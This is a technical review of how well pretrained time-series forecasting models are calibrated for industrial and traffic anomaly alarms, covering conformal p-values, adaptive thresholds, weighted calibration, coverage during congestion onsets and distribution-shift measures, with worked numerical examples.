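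That second score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), rewards narrow and accurate forecasts as well as calibrated ones, so a model can do well on it through accuracy alone, even if its probabilities are wrong. In Adler and colleagues' glucose test, ARIMA scored best on a close relative of CRPS, although its PCE was about three to five times that of the pretrained models. In *Beyond Earthbound Benchmarks*, CRPS improved with less frequent readings, while the accuracy of single-value forecasts fell considerably. The satellite results are therefore encouraging about forecasting in an unfamiliar domain, but they do not show how often a 90% interval would contain the next reading.

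### Correcting the probabilities with local data

An operator who has collected some local readings can measure how often they fall inside the model's forecast intervals and correct the intervals without retraining the model. If 12% of the readings fall below the predicted 5th percentile, the operator can relabel that forecast as the 12th percentile and use a lower forecast value as the new 5th. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested this kind of relabelling, using the earliest fifth of the forecasts to learn the correction and the rest to check it. On daily traffic data from Seattle, the correction raised the share of later values inside Chronos-2's 90% interval from 77% to 91%.

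Across all models and datasets, relabelling reduced the PCE by 37%. With correction data drawn at random from the whole period, the reduction was 67%, probably because those data were more like the test period. An operator has only past data to learn from, so 37% is the relevant figure.

The PCE pools forecasts for all distances, so errors in opposite directions can cancel and hide failures in particular operating regimes. When measured separately at each distance, the average error fell by only 19%, and it fell in 62% of the combinations of model and dataset. A single correction moves every forecast in the same direction, so if the model's 10th percentile is too high for the morning and too low for the evening, lowering it improves the morning forecasts but makes the evening ones worse.

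An early version of Moirai had an almost perfect PCE of 0.008 on hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, a dataset that Li, Xie and colleagues list among its documented training sources. Yet its coverage was wrong by as much as 38 percentage points at some hours of the day, and these errors largely cancelled out in the PCE. Relabelling slightly increased the average error at each distance, from 0.105 to 0.117.

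## Setting an alarm threshold with a known false-alarm rate

Relabelling a model's quantiles helps with ordinary forecasts, but an alarm depends on errors too rare for most models' quantiles to cover. Conformal prediction instead compares each new forecast error with the errors the same model made on this system during safe running, so it doesn't need the model's stated probabilities. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses this idea to build an alarm for pretrained forecasters.

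### From a rank to a probability

An operator first records n windows of safe running, called calibration data, and computes an anomaly score for each, such as the forecast error. The conformal p-value of a new window is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen level α. If there are 19 calibration windows and one of them scored at least as high as the new window, p is 2/20, or 0.1.

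The method assumes that the n calibration windows and the new safe window are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). A safe window therefore has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α.

This holds for any forecaster, however bad. A poor one makes large errors during calibration too, which raises the threshold. Its false-alarm rate is therefore still correct, but it misses more dangers.

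With n clean windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which limits how rare false alarms can be. For 999 clean windows, it is 0.001. A day has 1,440 one-minute windows, so a threshold at that level would produce about 1.4 false alarms a day. A rate of 1 in 10,000, or about one false alarm a week, requires 9,999 clean windows. An operator could record those in a week, but they would cover only one Sunday, and each minute would closely resemble the one before it.

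The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the true false-alarm rate for a single set. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down. For n = 999 windows and α = 0.001, k is 1 and the chance that the true rate is more than double the target is about 14%, so roughly one operator in seven would get more than 2.9 false alarms a day while expecting 1.4. With 9,999 windows and the same α, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

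Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, for a chosen share of operators, they are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 clean windows and a share of 90%, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046, which corresponds to 6.6 false alarms a day.

### When the live data change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability because the new scores no longer come from the same conditions as the old ones. If a pump's forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, a threshold of 3.29 standard deviations in either direction will flag 0.1% of them. If the errors grow by 50% in winter, 2.8% will exceed that threshold, and false alarms will rise from 1.4 a day to about 41. If the errors shrink instead, false alarms will fall, but a fault will have to be larger relative to normal variation before the monitor detects it.

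*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) warns that such false alarms can persist after a regime change. It recommends a separate detector for regime changes, which suspends the alarm until engineers have retrained the model on data from the new conditions. This would prevent the false alarms but leave the pump unmonitored just after a change, when unfamiliar conditions may be most likely to cause trouble.

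### Adjusting the threshold after every reading

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the monitor running and adjust its threshold instead. Their method produces a prediction interval at each step, and a monitor can raise an alarm whenever the reading falls outside it. After each step the method updates the level α_t that sets the width of the next interval:

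α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target rate, err_t is 1 if the reading fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A reading outside the interval lowers α_t, which widens the next interval, while a reading inside raises α_t slightly, which narrows the next interval.

Over T steps, the share of readings outside the intervals differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

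This holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. The proof relies only on the fact that α_t cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once α_t falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and no reading can fall outside it, so α_t rises again.

With a target of 90% coverage and γ = 0.005, the adaptive method kept coverage close to 90% throughout on four share prices, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The four were chosen from twelve because a fixed threshold clearly failed on them. Each coverage figure was an average over 500 trading days, so the result is weak evidence about coverage in any single week.

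For a monitor with a target of 0.001, the same step size would work badly. One alarm would lower α_t from 0.001 to about −0.004, making the interval infinitely wide. Each later minute would raise α_t by only 0.000005, so the monitor could not sound another alarm for about 13 hours. The long-run average would still be correct, because the silence would balance the earlier alarm.

A step size a hundred times smaller avoids these silences but weakens the guarantee. With one-minute readings, the formula guarantees an average false-alarm rate below 0.002 after 139 days if γ = 0.005, but only after 38 years if γ = 0.00005. These are worst cases, and with a good starting value the average should settle much sooner.

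The guarantee covers the average false-alarm rate, not the rate in any particular hour or operating regime, so the average can be correct even if there are far too many false alarms during start-up. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that the error rate may be off target in some states of the system. They also prove that the error rate will usually be close to the target at each step if the system changes slowly, but a sudden failure violates that condition.

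The choice of score also matters, because coverage varied much more widely around 90% when each error was not divided by the predicted variance. A pretrained forecaster may not predict that variance well enough. *Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling* found that several such models' intervals contained too few values in volatile periods, although their average coverage was close to the target. The paper considers two corrections, including adaptive conformal prediction, but widening an interval cannot fix it if its shape is wrong.

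### Giving past errors different weights

Martinez Gil and colleagues keep all the past errors but count some more than others. If past error i has a weight w_i between 0 and 1, the p-value becomes

p = (1 + total weight of past errors at least as large) / (1 + total weight of all past errors)

With every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

A pump's record might contain 999 past forecast errors, 900 from steady running and 99 from start-up. During a new start-up, the forecast misses by 0.5 bar. Nine of the earlier start-up errors were at least that large, but none of the steady-running errors were. With equal weights, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If each steady-running error has a weight of 0.1 instead, the total weight of the past errors is 189 and p is 10/190, or about 0.05. An alarm set to sound when p falls below 0.02 would therefore sound with equal weights but not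 with the reduced weights.

The method learns the weights from the p-values. When a system is safe and its p-values are correct, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them fall below 0.1. After every ten readings, the method measures how far the latest ten p-values are from an even spread, using the 1-Wasserstein distance that gives W1-ACAS its name. If the p-values are too small, the method gives more weight to large past errors and less to small ones.

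Each weight belongs to a time lag, such as "60 readings ago", rather than to a regime. The method can therefore learn to give more weight to errors from the same time yesterday, and plots of the learned weights show such periodic patterns. It would suit a pump that starts at six every morning, but probably not one that starts on demand, because the relevant past errors would lie at a different lag each time.

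The forecaster reads 52 values and predicts the next 15, so each new reading can be compared with up to 15 forecasts, made 1 to 15 steps earlier. The method computes a p-value for each forecast and takes the median as the final score. An alarm requires at least eight of the 15 p-values to fall below the threshold, which should filter out a single bad forecast.

Raising an alarm when the median p-value falls below α does not give a false-alarm rate of exactly α. If all 15 p-values are valid, on average at most 15α of them fall below α on a safe reading. The median falls below α only when at least eight of them do, which happens at most 15α/8 of the time. The true rate is therefore nearly twice α in the worst case, but it could also be well below α if the 15 errors are only loosely related.

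The weighted p-value has a guarantee under distribution shift, which Martinez Gil and colleagues take from earlier work. For a single forecast distance, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

where d_i, between 0 and 1, measures how much swapping the new error with past error i would change the distribution of the whole sequence. The best weights are therefore high for past errors from similar conditions and low for the rest. But an operator cannot observe d_i, and the bound treats the weights as given in advance, while the method learns them from the errors. Whether the stated rate is right has to be tested.

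### What the experiments found

Martinez Gil and colleagues tested the method on seven public collections of single-channel series, with three pretrained forecasters and no fine-tuning. For comparison, they applied two simpler rules to the same forecasts. One was ordinary conformal prediction with fixed calibration data, and the other assumed that errors follow a normal distribution. They also included detectors trained on the clean opening part of each series, of which a convolutional neural network (CNN) did best. These are the averages, using Chronos-Bolt for the forecasts:

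| Method | Point-adjusted F1 | False-alarm rate | Calibration error | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, adaptive conformal | 0.912 | 0.077 | 0.025 | 0.355 |
| Chronos, fixed conformal | 0.863 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.310 |
| Chronos, normal distribution | 0.716 | 0.123 | 0.075 | 0.265 |
| Locally trained CNN | 0.858 | 0.083 | 0.643 | 0.269 |

Calibration error is the gap between the stated false-alarm rate and the actual one. The CNN's calibration error is not a fair comparison because its scores were not meant to be probabilities.

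The adaptive method did best on all four measures, and its AUPRC is good for a forecaster with no local training. On VUS-PR, which tolerates small timing errors, the four methods scored almost the same, between 0.420 and 0.440.

The F1 scores overstate how well the monitors would work for a plant operator. Point-adjusted F1 counts a whole faulty stretch as caught if the alarm sounds once within it, so a monitor that sounds only at the start of a fault scores as well on that fault as one that sounds throughout. Martinez Gil and colleagues also chose each method's threshold in hindsight, using the value that scored best on the labelled test data.

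At those thresholds, the adaptive method's false-alarm rate averaged 7.7%, or 111 false alarms a day at one reading a minute. The results for the individual collections average only 3.9%, but that would still mean 56 false alarms a day. Results for stricter thresholds, plotted separately, are more reassuring because the actual rate was mostly at or below the stated one.

Most of the improvement in calibration over the fixed rule came from one of the seven collections, telemetry from NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars, where the calibration error fell from 0.159 to 0.022. On the other six, the error changed by less than 0.01 in either direction, so adapting the threshold probably matters much more on some systems than on others.

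For a system with several channels, the method computes a p-value for each channel and combines them. Chronos with Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, had a false-alarm rate of 3% on nine channels of drinking-water measurements, compared with 14% for the trained CNN. But its AUPRC was lower, at 0.231 against 0.294. Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, but the measurements in a water plant usually affect one another.

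The method needs little local data to start. At its standard setting, the weights must add up to at least 99, which takes about 165 readings, or less than three hours at one reading a minute. That setting only guarantees that p-values can go as low as about 0.01, and an alarm threshold at that level would allow 14 false alarms a day at the same reading rate. A threshold of 0.001 needs a total weight of at least 999. Each reading took about 0.025 seconds per channel on a data-centre GPU, so processing the 51 channels of the water treatment plant described earlier one after another would take 1.3 seconds, longer than the plant's one-second interval between readings.

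### A threshold that learns to accept a fault

An adaptive threshold cannot distinguish a legitimate change from a slowly developing fault. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method detects the change at the edge of an anomalous stretch and then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution". They present this as an advantage because it reduces alarms. For an operator who starts a shift during a fault, it is the same failure that TimesFM showed in the water plant. The two failures can combine when faulty readings fill the forecaster's 52-step window and shrink the forecast errors, and the threshold then adapts to the errors that remain.

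In one of their simulations, the readings vary with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean that rises by 1 every 500 steps, while the forecaster always predicts 0. By the end of the 6,000 steps, the readings are on average 11 standard deviations from the forecast. The adaptive method's p-values stayed closer to the correct ones than those of two simpler methods, but the correct p-values are defined by treating each new mean as normal. A monitor that was well calibrated by this standard would therefore treat the rising temperature of a failing bearing as normal.

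Even a few faults in the calibration data make later faults harder to detect. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, mixed unusual images into the calibration sets of six image collections. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector calibrated on clean data would have caught 1.96 times as many unusual images as one calibrated on data with 5% contamination, and 1.17 times as many as one with 1% contamination. With contaminated data, the false-alarm rate fell below its target, so an operator who checked only false alarms would have seen no problem.

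Automatically deleting the highest calibration scores failed because it also removed normal images and raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6% at 5% contamination. Bashari and colleagues recovered most of the lost detections by having a person label the 50 highest-scoring examples and removing only the real outliers. Engineers could do the same with a pump's 50 highest-scoring windows, if they can tell from the records which ones were faults.

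The problem also affects detectors without a pretrained model. Esteban Toscano, Pashami and colleagues note in *Online Learning Supported by Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Settings* that traditional online detectors struggle when they learn rare anomalies as normal.

*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) sets the alarm threshold relative to a running average of the anomaly score for each operating condition. A window enters the average only if its score is below a second threshold, called the update gate, so a sudden fault cannot raise the average. The power-grid monitor froze its context window for the same reason.

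If a fault develops slowly enough, its score stays below the gate. In an invented example, the baseline moves 1% of the way towards the new score each minute, the gate is 2 units above the baseline, and the alarm is 3 units above it. If a fault raises the score by 0.015 units a minute, the baseline follows about 1.5 units behind, so the score never reaches either threshold, even though it rises by almost 22 units in a day. A second alarm with a fixed threshold, set from the original clean data, would catch this fault, but it would also sound after every legitimate change until a person approved a new baseline.

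### Clean data and missed hazards

Clean data are enough to set a monitor's false-alarm rate, but not to measure how often it misses dangerous windows. A monitor that assigned random anomaly scores would pass every test of its false-alarm rate. With α set to 0.001, it would raise an alarm on 0.1% of safe windows, as intended, but it would also miss 99.9% of dangerous ones.

Measuring the miss rate requires recorded hazards. If a monitor misses 1% of hazards, its chance of catching 299 independent ones in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An operator who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% therefore needs to test it on 299 recorded hazards and have it catch them all. If it misses one, the operator needs 473. A plant with one hazard a month would take about 25 years to record 299.

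*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of calibration examples needed by using hazards instead of safe data. With 99 recorded hazards, the operator sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. If the next hazard is exchangeable with these, the chance that it scores lower and is missed is at most 1 in 100.

The claim based on 99 hazards is weaker than the one based on 299 because it is an average over possible sets of recordings. With 99 hazards, the chance that the monitor misses more than 1% of hazards is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, by the same reasoning that Bates and colleagues apply to false alarms. With 299 hazards, the chance falls to 5%.

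The low threshold can also cause many false alarms if even one recorded hazard looked almost normal. In Luo and colleagues' tests on driver warnings and robot grasping, the false-alarm rate was below 1% in many set-ups, but a score that was worse at separating hazards from normal cases would have raised it.

The recorded hazards must also resemble the future ones, so records of ninety-nine worn bearings do not support a claim about burst pipes. Luo and colleagues add that misses may cluster, since the guarantee covers each hazard separately. They consider this acceptable for a driver who will face at most one collision, but less so for a company with a large fleet, where many warnings could fail at once.

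## Forecast intervals at the onset of traffic congestion

Forecast intervals, like false-alarm rates, can be accurate on average but far off in one operating regime. Freeway traffic is a good system for studying this problem because it changes regime every working day, which makes the changes frequent enough to count. *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction* (2025) describes the abrupt shift from free flow to congestion, known as traffic flow breakdown. It adds that the usual error scores average over time and do not fully reflect what traffic managers need.

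### Coverage in each regime

In June 2026, researchers published a test of three zero-shot models from 2024, including Chronos-Bolt, on freeway speeds from two public datasets. METR-LA covers four months of 2012 in Los Angeles, and PEMS-BAY covers five months of 2017 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Sensors recorded speeds every five minutes, and the models forecast up to 60 minutes ahead, or 12 readings.

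The researchers used speed cut-offs to sort the results into free flow, transition and congestion, then scored each group separately, which they call regime-stratified evaluation. On PEMS-BAY, the average error was about 3 mph overall but 11 mph in transitions. The 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the actual speeds in free flow, but in transitions Chronos-Bolt's intervals contained only 54.9%. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the speed left the interval would do so for 45% of the readings in a transition instead of the intended 10%, and the usual rush hour would probably cause many of those alarms.

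Extrapolation may be a simpler explanation for part of this shortfall. Like TimesFM-3, Chronos-Bolt predicts only the 10th to the 90th percentile, so users have to extrapolate to get a 90% interval. In the forum thread *Training Data for Chronos Bolt*, anchovy asked about training versions with wider quantiles for supply-chain risk, and the reply pointed to Chronos-2. If the extrapolation is poor, an interval labelled 90% may behave more like an 80% interval. That would explain roughly 10 of the 35 missing points, though the good coverage in free flow suggests the real effect was smaller.

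### Two likely speeds and an interval between them

The researchers' main explanation is that transitions have two likely outcomes. When a road is close to breakdown, traffic an hour later will probably be either flowing or jammed.

In a hypothetical example, traffic will move at 60 to 70 mph if it keeps flowing and at 10 to 20 mph if it breaks down. The two outcomes are equally likely, as are all speeds within each range. A model that forecasts one typical speed, with some error around it, might predict 40 mph with a 90% interval of 25 to 55 mph, which will never contain the actual speed. A traffic controller who used this forecast would put the chance of a speed below 20 mph near zero, when it is actually one half.

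Average error does little to penalize such a forecast. In this example, any prediction between 20 and 60 mph has an expected absolute error of 25 mph, while a prediction of 65 mph has an expected error of about 26 mph. A prediction of 40 mph has the lowest expected squared error.

The correct 90% interval runs from 11 to 69 mph. It is 58 mph wide and includes many speeds that will not occur. Two bands, 10.5 to 19.5 mph and 60.5 to 69.5 mph, would also contain 90% of the outcomes, with a total width of only 18 mph.

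A model that predicts quantiles can express this. Amazon notes that quantile regression can capture distributions with several peaks. In the example, the correct 40th percentile is 18 mph and the correct 60th is 62 mph, so the gap appears as a jump in the middle of the forecast. A monitor would have to check all the quantiles to find the jump, because the two outermost ones don't show it.

It is harder for the model to recognise that two outcomes are possible. *Foundations without Fundamentals* gives some reason to doubt that current models do this well. On simple artificial trends and cycles, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto all shifted their forecasts towards the historical mean. On a road that is sometimes jammed and otherwise clear, the mean can be a speed that is rarely observed.

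If the chance of breakdown were 4% instead of 50%, even a correct 90% interval would not show that a jam was possible. To warn of such a risk, a monitor needs a more extreme quantile, like the one the aircraft monitor used.

### Why the average looks fine

Free flow hides this failure in the average, just as steady running could hide a pump's poor coverage during start-up. The following shares and coverages are invented, apart from the transition coverage, which is rounded from Chronos-Bolt's result:

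| Regime | Share of readings | Coverage of 90% intervals | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow | 90% | 92% | 82.8 points |
| Congestion | 6% | 85% | 5.1 points |
| Transition | 4% | 55% | 2.2 points |
| All readings | 100% | | 90.1% |

The average coverage is almost exactly on target, but it would still be 87.9% if every interval during the transitions missed the observed value. Most of the favourable calibration results for pretrained models, including those of Adler and colleagues, are averages of this kind.

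### Widening the intervals

The researchers first tried to repair the intervals with adaptive conformal inference, which widens them after misses and narrows them after hits. It gained only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points on PEMS-BAY.

The small gain is unsurprising because most of the feedback comes from free flow, so the interval settles at a width that suits those conditions. In live use, the feedback on a 60-minute forecast also arrives an hour late, when the transition may be over. In the invented example, the interval would have to widen from 30 to 58 mph to reach 90% coverage, which would make it too wide to be useful for the rest of the day.

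The advantage of this method is that it needs almost no local data. It can start with the first forecasts whose outcomes are known.

### Adding the sensor's own history

The researchers' own method, bimodal mixture augmentation, changes the shape of the forecast as well as its width. It combines the model's forecast with the distribution of past speeds at the same sensor, without retraining the model. If those past speeds include both jams and free flow, the combined forecast gives some probability to each.

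The invented example shows how such a mixture can work. Suppose the history gets a weight w and the model's forecast gets 1 − w:

mixed distribution = (1 − w) × model's forecast + w × sensor's history

Suppose also that the sensor recorded each of the two speed bands half the time in similar conditions. With w = 0.3, the mixture gives each band a probability of 15%. Its 5th percentile is 13.3 mph and its 95th is 66.7 mph, and the interval between them contains two-thirds of the actual speeds, up from none. For any w above 0.1, the coverage in this example is 1 − 0.1/w. At lower weights, coverage stays at zero because each band gets less than 5% of the probability, so both ends of the interval remain between the bands, where no speeds occur.

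These are the measured results for transitions on PEMS-BAY:

| Forecast | Coverage of 90% intervals | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | Recent speeds for the context window |
| Chronos-Bolt mixed with history | 71.2% | The above and a record of the sensor's past speeds |
| The same mixture with adaptive widening | 73.6% | The above and the outcomes of recent forecasts |
| History alone | 81.7% | A record of the sensor's past speeds |

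The historical forecast, which samples from the sensor's past speeds, was the simplest method and had the best coverage in transitions, but its overall accuracy was far worse than that of the pretrained models. The mixture kept the pretrained model's accuracy and closed about 60% of the coverage gap between Chronos-Bolt and the historical forecast, or 70% with widening added. It still missed 26% of the speeds in transitions, when it should have missed 10%.

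This repair requires a record of past breakdowns from the same sensor, which a new site lacks. A sensor on a road that jams every weekday would record about 20 breakdowns in four weeks, so a traffic agency could use the method within a month or two. A water plant whose pumps fail once in several years could not collect enough failures in that time. The record also would not help much with a rare cause, such as a crash on a road that is normally clear at that hour.

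An operator with enough history for the mixture could also train a local model, but its coverage might still be poor in some regimes. Pratap (2026), in *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, trained a model on Indian electricity prices. Its 80% intervals contained 81% of prices overall but only 64% in low-price periods.

Pratap's model handles one kind of two-peaked outcome explicitly. About a quarter of the prices were at or very near a ceiling of 10,000 rupees per megawatt-hour, so a separate classifier estimates the probability p that the next price will be at or near that ceiling. The published forecast is p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × the ordinary forecast. With p = 0.5 and an ordinary forecast of 3,000 rupees, the result is 6,500, again between two likely outcomes. For a monitor, p would be more useful than the blended forecast. A traffic monitor could likewise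 estimate the probability of a breakdown directly, but it would need recorded breakdowns to learn from.

### How far to trust the split

Each run of the freeway test covered only 50 test windows and 30 sensors, chosen because their roads were prone to congestion. Transitions make up a small part of such data, and nearby sensors often record the same jam, so the 54.9% may be based on few independent breakdowns. The overall figures also do not represent a typical stretch of freeway, because the test used congestion-prone roads.

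Splitting results by regime can make a forecast look worse than it is if the groups depend on the outcome. For example, a perfect 90% interval covers none of the cases that fall below its 5th percentile, because those cases were chosen for falling outside it. Pratap notes that low-price periods are also defined after the fact. The same concern applies to transitions to the extent that the speed being forecast determines which cases are labeled as transitions.

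The researchers scored the historical forecast on the same transitions, which allows a check on this effect. That forecast reached 81.7%, so about three-quarters of Chronos-Bolt's shortfall from 90% was avoidable, though avoiding it would probably have required much wider intervals.

A special threshold for transitions helps an operator only if the monitor can recognise a transition while it is happening, so a label that depends on later speeds comes too late.

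### What is known about newer models

A search found no study of newer models that reports interval coverage separately for each operating regime. The study with the most similar data is *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues, 2026), which tested Chronos-2 on both freeway datasets. The model's 80% intervals contained 77.9% of the speeds on PEMS-BAY and 71.5% on METR-LA.

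These coverage figures are averages over all regimes. If transitions made up 4% of the PEMS-BAY readings, as in the earlier illustration, the two-point shortfall could mean that coverage was below 30% during transitions and exactly on target everywhere else. The averages therefore don't show whether Chronos-2 has improved on Chronos-Bolt during transitions.

Chronos-2's accuracy on METR-LA suggests that local history contains information the model does not extract from its context window. Its average error on 60-minute forecasts was 4.72 mph, compared with 4.19 mph for a plain historical average, even though its window held the previous week of speeds. On PEMS-BAY, Chronos-2 was more accurate, with an average error of 1.95 mph compared with 2.58 mph for the historical average.

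*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) comes closest to testing regimes separately. It compares ordinary hours with price spikes, defined as the lowest and highest 5% of prices in the 2025 test data. Given only past prices, Chronos-2's average error was 128% higher in spikes, and TimesFM 2.5's was 147% higher. The error of CING-LEAR, a model built for electricity prices and trained on local data, was 99% higher, so much of the difficulty comes from the spikes themselves. Pan and Ezzat did not measure interval coverage separately for spikes, and their definition of a spike depends on the price being forecast.

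*t0* reports coverage for another electricity market, in Texas, where the 80% intervals of its two models contained 74% to 75% of the prices. The intervals covered some peaks but missed the extreme spikes.

Artificial data let researchers control when the regime changes. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) used series that alternate between steady rises and steady falls, switching after a fixed number of steps. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 each received 200 steps and forecast the next 200. TimesFM's forecasts began to deviate from the pattern when the reversals were 25 steps apart, and Chronos-2's when they were 50 steps apart.

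A window of 200 steps contains seven reversals at a spacing of 25 but only three at a spacing of 50. The models may therefore have failed because they had seen too few changes, or because each phase lasted too long. Jander and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. If the models had seen too few changes, a longer window should help on a freeway, where 200 five-minute readings cover less than 17 hours and may include only one or two breakdowns. A week of readings would include at least five breakdowns on a road that jams every weekday.

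### Telling the model what is coming

A model can also receive information about the next regime from outside the series. In one of Amazon's examples, Chronos-2 forecasts the sales of a shop that closes for an extended period. When the model receives only the sales data, it has no information about why sales fell to zero, and its intervals become too wide. When it also receives a series that records whether the shop is open, its intervals stay narrow during the closure and it forecasts the return of sales at the reopening. A schedule of lane closures might improve a traffic forecast in the same way.

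In Pan and Ezzat's test, adding inputs such as electricity demand and fuel prices reduced Chronos-2's error by 19% during price spikes and by 11% in ordinary hours. With these inputs, the error was still about twice as high during spikes as in ordinary hours.

Most breakdowns do not follow a schedule. The best warning often comes from a sensor further down the road, where the queue forms first, but Chronos-2 may make little use of it. *Foundations without Fundamentals* tested a similar case on the Delaware River, with two gauges about 100 miles apart and a delay of roughly 14 hours between them. Adding the second gauge reduced Chronos-2's error by 5.9%. It reduced the error of DLinear, a local model with 840 parameters, by 24.2%, bringing it level with Chronos-2.

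## Weekend traffic and the failure of shift measures to predict error

A forecaster that fails in one operating regime would do less harm if the operator could tell when it was failing. Engineers often look for signs of failure by measuring how far recent readings differ from a reference set, and they investigate the largest differences first. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested three such measures and found that none identified the conditions in which Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 forecast traffic badly.

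### Three measures of distribution shift

Suppose a road sensor counts 100, 200 and 300 vehicles in three periods on a weekday, and 250, 80 and 150 in the same periods on a Saturday. The simplest measure of the shift is the difference between the two means, 200 and 160, which is 40 vehicles.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average gap between readings when both lists are sorted and paired by rank. Here the pairs are 100 and 80, 200 and 150, and 300 and 250, so the distance is (20 + 50 + 50) / 3, which is also 40.

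The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between two samples in the share of readings at or below any one value. Two of the three Saturday counts are at or below 150, compared with one of the three weekday counts, so the statistic is 1/3.

All three measures ignore the order of the readings. They would give the same results if Saturday's busiest period came last instead of first, but a forecaster that predicted the weekday order would make quite different errors.

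### Nine shifts in three road networks

Bishi and colleagues used the two freeway speed datasets from the previous section, METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, and a year of vehicle counts from 716 sensors in San Diego. They did not tune either model. For each sensor, the models used the last 512 values to forecast the next 12, which cover one hour in the speed datasets and three hours in the San Diego data.

In each dataset, they compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak hours with rush hours, and one geographical cluster of sensors with the rest. The table gives the Wasserstein-1 distance for each shift and the change in the models' mean absolute error. Distances are comparable only within a dataset.

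| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekends | 4.3 mph | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 mph | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 mph | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekends | 4.2 mph | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 mph | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 mph | −19.9% | −20.1% |
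| San Diego | Weekends | 55.1 vehicles | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 vehicles | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego | Other sensors | 92.6 vehicles | −26.1% | −25.7% |

San Diego weekends had the smallest distance in their dataset but were the only change of time that made the forecasts worse. In all three datasets, the off-peak hours had the largest distance and the biggest improvement. An operator who investigated the largest distances first would have started with the hours when the models did best.

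The weekend failure is clearer for Chronos-2 than for TimesFM. When Bishi and colleagues resampled the test days, the 95% interval for the change in error was 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 but −2% to 20% for TimesFM, which includes zero.

Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). The other two measures gave correlations of −0.25 and −0.41, also far from significant. These results are not evidence of a reliable relation in either direction, so they do not show that larger shifts are safer. With only nine cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in magnitude before p falls below 0.05, so the test could easily miss a moderate relation.

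The correlation may be negative largely because some periods are easier to forecast than others. Absolute errors also tend to be smaller when there are fewer vehicles. In San Diego's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third, but its error relative to the traffic rose by 63%. When Bishi and colleagues instead measured how much of its advantage over a plain historical average each model lost, the correlation was +0.02. San Diego weekends still had the largest loss of the nine.

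All the evidence comes from road traffic and two models. The result for the San Diego sensor clusters also changed sign when Bishi and colleagues drew the clusters differently. Leaked test data is less of a concern than usual because both sides of each comparison come from the same dataset.

### Why a change of level can leave the error unchanged

This is partly because both models rescale their input. According to Amazon, Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of the context window from every reading and divides by the standard deviation. It then compresses extreme values and reverses these steps on the output.

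Let x be the window, m(x) its mean and s(x) its standard deviation, and let g be whatever the model does to the standardised window. The forecast is

f(x) = s(x) · g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x)

Now multiply every reading by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s(x), so the standardised window is

(ax + b − a·m(x) − b) / (a·s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

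This is the same as before, so g gives the same output. Reversing the standardisation then gives

f(ax + b) = a·s(x) · g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b

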